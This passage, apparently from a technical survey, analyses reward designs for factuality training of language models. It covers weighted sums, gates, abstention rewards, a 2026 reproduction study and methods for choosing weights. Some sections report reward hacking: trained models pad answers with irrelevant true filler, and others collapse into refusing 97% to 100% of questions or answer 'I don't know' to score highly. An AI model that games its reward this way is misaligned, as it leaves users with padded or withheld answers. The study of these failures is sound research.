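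The relevance term deters this padding only if the answer's expected loss on that term exceeds 0.165. With a relevance weight of 0.1, an answer can lose at most 0.1. If the padding lowers the chance of winning the comparison from 60% to 30%, the expected loss is only 0.03, and the relevance weight would have to exceed 0.55 to outweigh the gain. Even without the detail term, the padding gains 0.1003, so it would still slightly raise the total reward if it turned a certain win into a certain defeat.

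Adding $n$ filler claims always raises the first term, by

$$\frac{n\,(T+1-S)}{(T+1)(T+1+n)}$$

The bracket in the numerator is the number of unsupported claims plus one, so padding raises the reward most when an answer has many unsupported claims to dilute. For an answer with the main model's average counts, 29.0 supported claims and 10.8 unsupported ones, ten filler claims add about 0.057. At a relevance weight of 0.1, they still increase the total reward unless they lower the chance of winning by more than 57 percentage points.

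In the experiment, the relevance term worked better than this calculation suggests. The calculation describes which answers the reward favours, but the model may not learn to produce them during training. If the four sampled answers to a question are about equally precise, a win in the comparison can decide which one the model learns from. The run also ended after one pass through the questions, and a longer run might have produced more padding.

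A more direct remedy is to count a claim in the numerator only if it is both supported and relevant. The padded answer then scores 10/23, or 0.435, so padding lowers its reward by 0.334. This rule applies a gate to each claim instead of to the whole answer. A milder version removes irrelevant claims from both the numerator and the denominator. The padded answer would keep its 0.769, so padding would not change the reward, but neither would false claims about other subjects.

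To try these rules on the tides question, we have to invent claim counts that match the scores. We also assume that the judge prefers A and C, but not B or D, to the reference answer. We set the relevance weight to 0.1 and leave out the detail term.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | Reward | Reward counting only relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
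| B | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.196 |
| C | 20 | 14 | 10 | 0.767 | 0.576 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The published rule ranks B first by a wide margin, although most of B is about lunar craters and the Apollo landings. Counting only relevant claims ranks C first and B last.

### Five methods on one base model

This is one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained for their October 2026 study. The other four also have piecewise rules. FLAME ranks answers by precision if the prompt asks for facts and by general quality if it doesn't, a switch much like the flags in Llama 2's reward. FactAlign labels an answer desirable if its F1 at 100 exceeds the model's own average. KnowRL scores correct, wrong and abstaining answers differently, and FAITH uses a stepped reward that depends on what the model seems to know.

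None of the five fully matched its published results in its original setup. FLAME scored higher for factuality on biographies than published (54.2 against 47.9), but it won only 37.7% of comparisons with a model given ordinary training, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 F1 points higher than its starting model. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the original recipe's general-purpose data, its F1 fell by 2.6 points.

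Every method in the common benchmark was used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the results for biographies. In the last two columns, a claim counts only if it is supported and a language model judged it relevant.

| Method | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
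| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had high precision, but only because its answers were nearly empty. The method of Chen and colleagues raised relevance-filtered F1 by 0.017, which was statistically significant, but not after Amatya and colleagues raised $K$ from 20 to 23.

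Each method that wrote long answers produced 490 biographies, of which 178 to 223 contained at least one filler claim. On general factual instructions, crediting only relevant claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points.

They attribute the padding to the reward. Among the biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method, those with more filler claims had higher rewards, as expected from the formula. The factuality term was also much larger than the relevance term. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. A second training run without the relevance term gave nearly the same results.

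The run without the relevance term produced several answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. The relevance term could have added at most 0.1 to a good answer, so a relevant biography would still have needed a factuality score above 0.83 to get a higher reward.

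But filler was common before training too. On biographies, the relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from those of the model trained on this reward. On the general instructions, it removed 4.0 and 4.4. The reward does not discourage filler, but these figures give little sign that it caused much of the filler in this experiment.

### How far the reproduction reaches

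The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is a weak test of the original result because it used much less training. They ran the method of Chen and colleagues for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, trained small adapters (a limited set of extra parameters) instead of the whole model, and ran each method only once. They predicted that the gain would be far smaller than the published one. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell slightly in the reproduction.

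The short training also makes it hard to judge the relevance term. The term had no effect after 400 steps, but this doesn't contradict the ten-point gain in win rate that Chen and colleagues measured after a full run. Most of the model's drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came before it was trained with the reward. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.6% during the fine-tuning stage, then to 23.1% with the reward.

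The relevance filter is much less reliable when it removes claims than when it keeps them. Two of the researchers checked its decisions by hand, and in the cases where they agreed with each other, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true amount of filler is therefore probably smaller than the filtered scores suggest. These errors would also affect training if a developer used the filter in the reward. If it wrongly removed two supported claims from an answer with 10 supported claims out of 12, the strict rule would lower the first term from 0.769 to 0.615, while the milder rule would lower it only to 0.727.

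The original study also has limitations. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the answers, and they used two versions of the same claim checker to measure factuality in training and testing. They didn't count irrelevant claims, so some of the 23% increase in supported claims may be filler.

Filler can't explain the whole improvement, because adding true statements doesn't reduce the number of unsupported claims, which fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Part of this drop came from leaving out uncertain details. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model claimed that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model made no claims of this kind, but it padded its answer with safe remarks, such as that the hospital, like many others, had played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

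There is fairly good evidence that this reward reduces false claims after full training. The evidence that it keeps answers relevant is weaker because it depends on one model's overall preferences. A full-length training run that also checked each claim for relevance would help settle whether answers stay relevant.

### When guessing beats abstaining

Leaving out an uncertain detail is a small form of abstaining. For questions with short answers, several researchers reward abstention directly, using a piecewise rule with one value for a correct answer, another for "I don't know" and a third for a wrong answer. If these values are $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$, and the model is right with probability $p$, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when

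$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

Under KnowRL's correctness term, a guess with probability $p$ of being correct gets an average reward of $3p - 1$, while abstaining gets 1. Guessing therefore has the higher average reward only when $p$ is above two thirds. The table below compares this term with the other rewards.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Guess if confidence exceeds |
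|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, correctness term | +2 | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the correctness term: +1 or −1 for format, and the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning, from 0 to 1. The reasoning term can lower the confidence threshold for guessing. If the reasoning behind a guess earns 0.5 and a refusal contains no facts to check, the model should guess when it is more than 50% sure.

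They tested the method on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered only five questions correctly both before and after training, so the drop in wrong answers equals the rise in refusals. This still helps readers who would otherwise believe the wrong answers.

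If a model is right about 2% of the time and estimates that accurately, it maximises this reward by refusing almost everything. Four of the KnowRL runs by Amatya and colleagues collapsed this way, with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth run, which used a lower learning rate and a preliminary fine-tuning stage, refused 0.2% of questions. Its average reward was about −0.64, whereas by the published formula a model that refused every question in the right format would earn 2. The reward therefore favours the collapse, and the fifth run avoided it by staying far from the highest-scoring policy.

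In one test, KnowRL's released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% for its starting model. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excluded refusals.

FAITH tries to reward abstention only where the model lacks knowledge. It samples several answers to each question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether its response reflects that knowledge. These two estimates define four states, each with a reward of +2, +1, −1 or −2. FAITH also writes the estimated state into the prompt.

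In the reproduction, the FAITH model almost never refused, although the method classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown. The average length of the model's biographies fell from 274 words to 3 during fine-tuning on short reference answers, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward doesn't seem to have caused the drop.

### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

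Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards in *TruthRL*. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while their own reward gave 0 for abstaining. They trained with GRPO on one set of questions and tested on four. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
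| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Under the binary reward, a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals gives the model nothing to learn from, but under TruthRL the refusals in that group have positive advantages. If the group also contains correct answers, a refusal has a positive advantage only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This is the same 50% threshold, applied to the share of the group's non-refusals that are correct instead of to the model's confidence.

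The gain in caution cost some correct answers. Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL avoided 28.9 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 7.8 correct ones. Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, with these results on the set they had trained on:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
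| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it had the highest score for truthfulness, which they define as correct answers minus wrong ones. That measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours their choice. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to the reader, the +0.5 reward would score higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2.

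TruthRL also tested an idea close to FAITH's. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and rewarded abstention with +1 if none was correct. This improved results with the binary reward but lowered TruthRL's average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the samples became outdated as the model learned.

### A veto on contradictions

In a long answer, a single reward for being correct has to cover many claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict veto. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved web passages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for relevance or completeness, and "I don't know" also earns 1. In the tides example, B and D would earn 1, while A and C would earn 0, assuming the passages contradict C's wrong figures.

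Under this rule, a guess never gets a higher reward than abstaining. Only the KL penalty keeps the model informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001 in one test, the model learned to write very short answers with little information. A weight of 0.003 prevented this.

A strict veto is more practical if it rejects answers for contradicted claims rather than unsupported ones. In the human check by Song and colleagues, search results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. If those shares applied independently to each claim, 57% of answers with 20 claims would have no contradicted claims, but almost none would have support for all 20. But an invented detail about an obscure person passes a contradiction check if no retrieved page mentions it.

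The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three different rewards. The table gives the share of wrong claims in long answers, the share of wrong short answers, and the result on AlpacaEval, where a judge model assesses overall quality.

| Training reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
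| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradiction veto | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The veto reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore in long answers and much more in short ones, with almost no loss of quality on AlpacaEval. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. The model trained on VeriScore wrote shallower answers, which the researchers attribute to partial credit for irrelevant facts and obvious truths.

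They also tested some of the differences between the two rewards separately, and neither a threshold nor a check for contradictions was enough on its own. Converting VeriScore to a yes/no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still reduced quality. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the model again produced true but less relevant statements. Under the veto, an answer with even one contradiction earns nothing, and adding filler can't restore its reward.

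This is the best evidence here for a gate on factuality, but the VeriScore reward in the comparison had no relevance term. Adding one restored the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the veto might not have had the same advantage over their weighted sum.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a weighted sum with a gate on both factuality and relevance while keeping everything else the same. ALARM's gate was on overall quality, and the controlled comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used medical checklists.

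A direct test could use the same model, questions and graders as Chen and colleagues and change only the reward rule. One copy of the model would receive $S/(T+1)$ plus 0.1 for winning the comparison. Another would receive $S/(T+1)$ only if its answer won and its precision reached a set threshold. If answers won 50% of the time and were independent, about 6% of groups of four would contain no winner. The precision threshold would leave more groups without a passing answer. People would then have to check the relevance of individual claims, because a model trained to win one judge's comparisons may have learned that judge's preferences.

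## Choosing weights and thresholds

Even this test would require someone to choose two numbers, the weight of 0.1 and the precision threshold. Other rules need exponents, reference answers or penalties. A Lagrange multiplier sets a weight automatically, but only after the developer has chosen a target, and methods that change the weights during training also have settings to choose.

### Searching on a validation set

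The simplest method is trial and error. A developer trains one model per setting, measures each on a validation set (questions kept out of training), and keeps the setting with the best result. The number of training runs grows quickly. There are 36 ways to choose three positive weights that add up to one in steps of 0.1, so trying five thresholds with each would take 180 runs.

The choice then depends on the validation measure, which has to rank models with different strengths. For the tides question, using the plain average of the three scores would not steer the search away from answer A, while using each answer's lowest score would steer it toward C. The developer still has to decide how to combine the scores, but for validation instead of training.

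Models trained with different weights or thresholds can be compared using a validation measure that would be too slow for training. For example, experts could read 200 answers from each model and say which model they would rather use, without any formula for combining scores. Wu and colleagues used a looser test for Fine-Grained RLHF, choosing weights that let all three rewards rise.

A search can only choose among the models it produces, so if every candidate rule is a weighted sum, even perfect human judges can only find the best weighted sum of those tried. The winning setting may also have scored highest by chance. If 24 settings were equally good and their results differed only by chance, the best result would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Training a second model with the winning setting is a simple way to check whether the result holds up.

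### When extra weight lowers a score

Developers who choose weights by hand usually assume that raising a weight raises the matching score. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with models that turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on how well it followed 16 rules of the notation, how simple it was, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores, or −1 if the output wasn't a valid diagram.

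They gave each dimension a weight of 0.6 in turn, with 0.2 for each of the other two, and compared the results with equal weights. The training algorithm was related to GRPO and also standardizes rewards within a group, here of four outputs. All the models in the table were first trained on 1,552 example diagrams. The scores are averages over the valid diagrams among 105 test outputs.

| Model | Training reward | Notation rules | Simplicity | Match | Valid diagrams |
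|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extra weight on rules | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extra weight on simplicity | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extra weight on match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
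| Qwen2.5 14B | Equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Extra weight on rules | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Extra weight on simplicity | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Extra weight on match | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, giving a dimension extra weight always lowered its score compared with equal weights. For Qwen, simplicity was the only dimension whose score rose when it got extra weight.

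If invalid outputs count as −1, the equal-weight model would have earned more reward than the model trained on uneven weights in five of the six cases, even under those uneven weights. For example, the Llama model trained with extra weight on rules would average about 0.32 under its own reward, while the equal-weight model would average 0.81 under that same reward. Training on uneven weights therefore failed to find policies that would have earned more reward.

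Rombach and colleagues suggest that a large weight on one score makes the ranking within each group of four diagrams depend mostly on that score. If the diagrams barely differ on it, the ranking is mostly noise. All three scores also depend on the same diagram, so changing it to improve one score can lower the others.

The recommendation to use equal weights by default rests on limited evidence. The experiment included only one uneven ratio and one training run per setting. Two separate but mathematically identical implementations of the equal-weight reward produced Llama models whose scores on the notation rules differed by 0.059. When Llama was trained with reinforcement learning without first training on example diagrams, it scored 0.664 on the rules with equal weights and 0.867 with extra weight on the match, which also improved the other two dimensions. The experiment is stronger evidence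 that developers need to measure the effect of a weight than that equal weights are best.

The size of the penalty also mattered, but only for Qwen. With equal weights, giving invalid outputs a reward of 0 instead of −1 lowered Qwen's score on the rules from 0.888 to 0.750. Its standard deviation was only 0.002 because the model drew nearly the same simple structure for every description. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different valid diagrams.

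Standardization may have contributed. Suppose three valid diagrams receive rewards of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and a fourth output is invalid. The gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams is 0.29 if the invalid output receives 0, but only 0.13 if it receives −1. The penalty therefore weakens the training signal that favours the best valid diagram over the others.

### Weights learned from preferences

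A developer with many human judgements can learn the weights from them. In the simplest version, people choose between pairs of answers, and a program finds the weights that best predict their choices from the differences in scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, went further with ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. It first predicts 19 ratings for an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt $x$ and produces a weight $g_i(x)$ for each rating:

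$$r(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,s'_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

Most of the ratings favoured long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the corrected rating $s'_i$ no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then trained the gating network on pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher reward, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

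The gating network sets the weights without using the answer's scores, so it isn't a gate in the sense used earlier. Suppose it gives factuality, relevance and completeness weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a question about a drug dose, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for a request for gift ideas. An answer with scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 would get a reward of 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.9 for the second. The rule is nonlinear across prompts, since no fixed set of weights gives both rewards, but for any single prompt it is an ordinary weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate between scores. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so no gating network of this kind could put C first for the tides question.

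ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gating network from that of the 19 ratings.

Learned weights also reflect what annotators overlook. If annotators often miss false statements, they will choose many false answers, and the network will learn to give factuality too little weight.

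### Leaving the combination to a judge

A judge model can combine the criteria itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach, called implicit scoring, with a weighted sum, called explicit scoring, using rubrics that a language model wrote for each prompt. Explicit scoring takes a weighted average of yes/no verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common pitfalls. In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

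Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones, three optional ones and one pitfall. An answer that fails only the essential criterion gets 3.2/4.2, or 0.76, under explicit scoring. But if the essential criterion is a safe drug dose, a judge that rates the whole answer might give it 2 out of 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Implicit scoring gave the best results overall. Its relative improvement over a judge that rated answers without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues found explicit weights easier to interpret but hard to tune.

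Those percentages mainly reflect the value of having a rubric, because the judge in the comparison had none. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning its preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have fixed correct answers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that had no rubric, and 31.7% when the judge had only a reference answer. With implicit scoring, it scored 35.9% when a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and 34.8% when humans wrote them.

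They also varied the content of the rubrics. The result was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Removing criteria seems to have mattered more than removing the labels, though differences of one or two points may be noise.

With implicit scoring, the developer relies on a combination rule that nobody has written down. Under this rule, some faults alone may be enough for a low score, which is often desirable, but the rule may also vary between similar prompts or change when the developer switches judges. An unwritten rule can still work better than an explicit one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single overall score preserved appropriateness much better than a weighted sum of the same criteria.

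### Letting users choose the weights

No single set of weights suits both the student and the editor. A developer could train a separate model for every weighting users might want, but three methods need less compute.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of the model on each reward, all from the same starting model. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

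With three rewards, three training runs give a continuous range of models. To serve a particular user, the developer tests several values of $\lambda$ on validation questions and keeps the best, with no further training. Averaging works because the copies stay close to their shared starting point. It generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

Rame and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the averaged models with models each trained on a different weighted sum of the rewards, measuring the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. For news articles, the area was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the weighted-sum models. For Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. Two training runs therefore gave nearly the same choice of trade-offs as many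 more runs.

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, still needs a run for each weighting but makes the runs cheaper. It extends DPO, the method that learns from stored pairs of answers. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse, so a policy's probabilities reveal the reward for which it is best. If that reward is a weighted sum, we can solve for one of its scores, such as people's overall preference $s_k$:

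$$s_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{i \ne k} w_i\,s_i(x,y)\right)$$

The difference in $s_k$ between two answers predicts which one people prefer. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Training adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the stored choices. The other scores come from reward models that need training only once. Zhou and colleagues report that this method uses about a third of the computing power of reinforcement learning with weighted sums and gives results that are as good or better. One of their tests used the questions from Fine-Grained RLHF and combined overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness.

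Directional Preference Alignment (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*) needs only one model, which receives the user's weights in its prompt. To train it, the researchers pick a question and a set of weights at random and have the model write several answers. They then train the model to produce the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores when given that question and those weights, and repeat the process. Weights can be negative. Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 20. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the weighted sum is 20 for the long answer and 36 for the short one, so the model learns to answer briefly when given those weights. With Mistral-7B, the researchers could trade helpfulness against verbosity by changing only the weights.

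All three methods have the same limits as the weighted sum. In Rewarded Soups, each copy learns from one reward, so no copy learns that relevance matters less in a false answer. Some average of the copies is guaranteed to be best for a user only if that user's preference is a weighted sum. A user with other preferences can still pick the average they like most, but their choice is limited to those averages.

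MODPO's central step works only if the rewards are added. If the reward were preference multiplied by factuality, solving for preference would divide $\log Z(x)$ by each answer's factuality, so the term would no longer cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

Directional Preference Alignment would be the easiest of the three to change, because it uses the weighted sum only to select the best of the sampled answers. A developer could replace the sum with a product, or let the user state a minimum factuality in the prompt, and leave the other steps as they are. If users could set the minimum, the training examples would have to cover many minimums as well as many weights.

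### Finding a threshold by comparing answers

Users may not know whether they want a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Suppose someone makes these two choices:

| First answer | Second answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality 0.9, relevance 0.4 | Factuality 0.8, relevance 0.6 | Second |
| Factuality 0.5, relevance 0.4 | Factuality 0.4, relevance 0.6 | First |

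In both cases, the second answer scores 0.1 lower on factuality and 0.2 higher on relevance. The first choice fits a weighted sum only if $0.2\,w_R > 0.1\,w_F$, and the second choice only if $0.2\,w_R < 0.1\,w_F$, so no weights fit both.

The choices could come from a saturating curve or from a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. To help tell these apart, the developer can offer the same trade for a drop in factuality from 0.3 to 0.2. If the person accepts, the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 probably mattered because it crossed a threshold. If they refuse again, that would fit a saturating curve, but also a gate that ignores relevance in answers below the threshold. To check for such a gate, the developer can offer two answers with a factuality of 0.3 and very different relevance, and see whether the person has a preference.

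*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) turns this kind of questioning into an algorithm. It approximates a curve with straight pieces that meet at chosen breakpoints and describes the curve by how much it rises over each piece. Every choice a person makes rules out some combinations of rises. The algorithm designs each round of questions to cut through the centre of the combinations that remain.

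To apply this idea, let an answer's value be $g(s_F) + w\,s_R$, where $g$ rises by $d_1$ as factuality goes from 0 to 0.5 and by $d_2$ from 0.5 to 1, with $d_1 + d_2 = 1$. The first choice in the table implies $w > d_2$ and the second implies $w < d_1$, so more than half of the value gained from factuality comes from raising it from 0 to 0.5. If the person makes the same second choice even when the less factual answer has a relevance of 0.7, then $d_1 > 1.5\,w$. Since $w > d_2$, $d_1$ must be above 0.6.

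This example goes slightly beyond the published method, which handles either a weighted sum of several attributes or a curve for a single one. With a single attribute, there are no trade-offs to ask about, so the questions are about lotteries. For example, a developer could ask whether someone prefers a model whose factuality is always 0.5 or one that scores 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. If they choose the first, $d_1$ is above 0.5. The algorithm's own lotteries can be much harder to judge, because a curve with four pieces may need lotteries with five possible outcomes.

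For a weighted sum of three attributes, Wei and colleagues prove that each round of two questions reduces the radius of the smallest ball containing the weights that are still possible by at least 29%. Seven rounds, or 14 questions, therefore bring the radius below a tenth of its original size.

The proof assumes that people never make mistakes. If someone answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 14 right is 49%, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out their true weights. Bayesian methods are safer because they treat weights that conflict with an answer as less likely instead of excluding them. The method for curves also assumes that the value never jumps, so it can only approximate a hard threshold with a very steep piece between two close breakpoints.

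People also need to see the differences between the answers. Someone who knows nothing about tides might prefer A, the magnetism answer, because it seems complete. Their choice would suggest that they care little about factuality, when they just didn't notice the error. A developer should therefore mark the false claims in both answers before asking which one is better.
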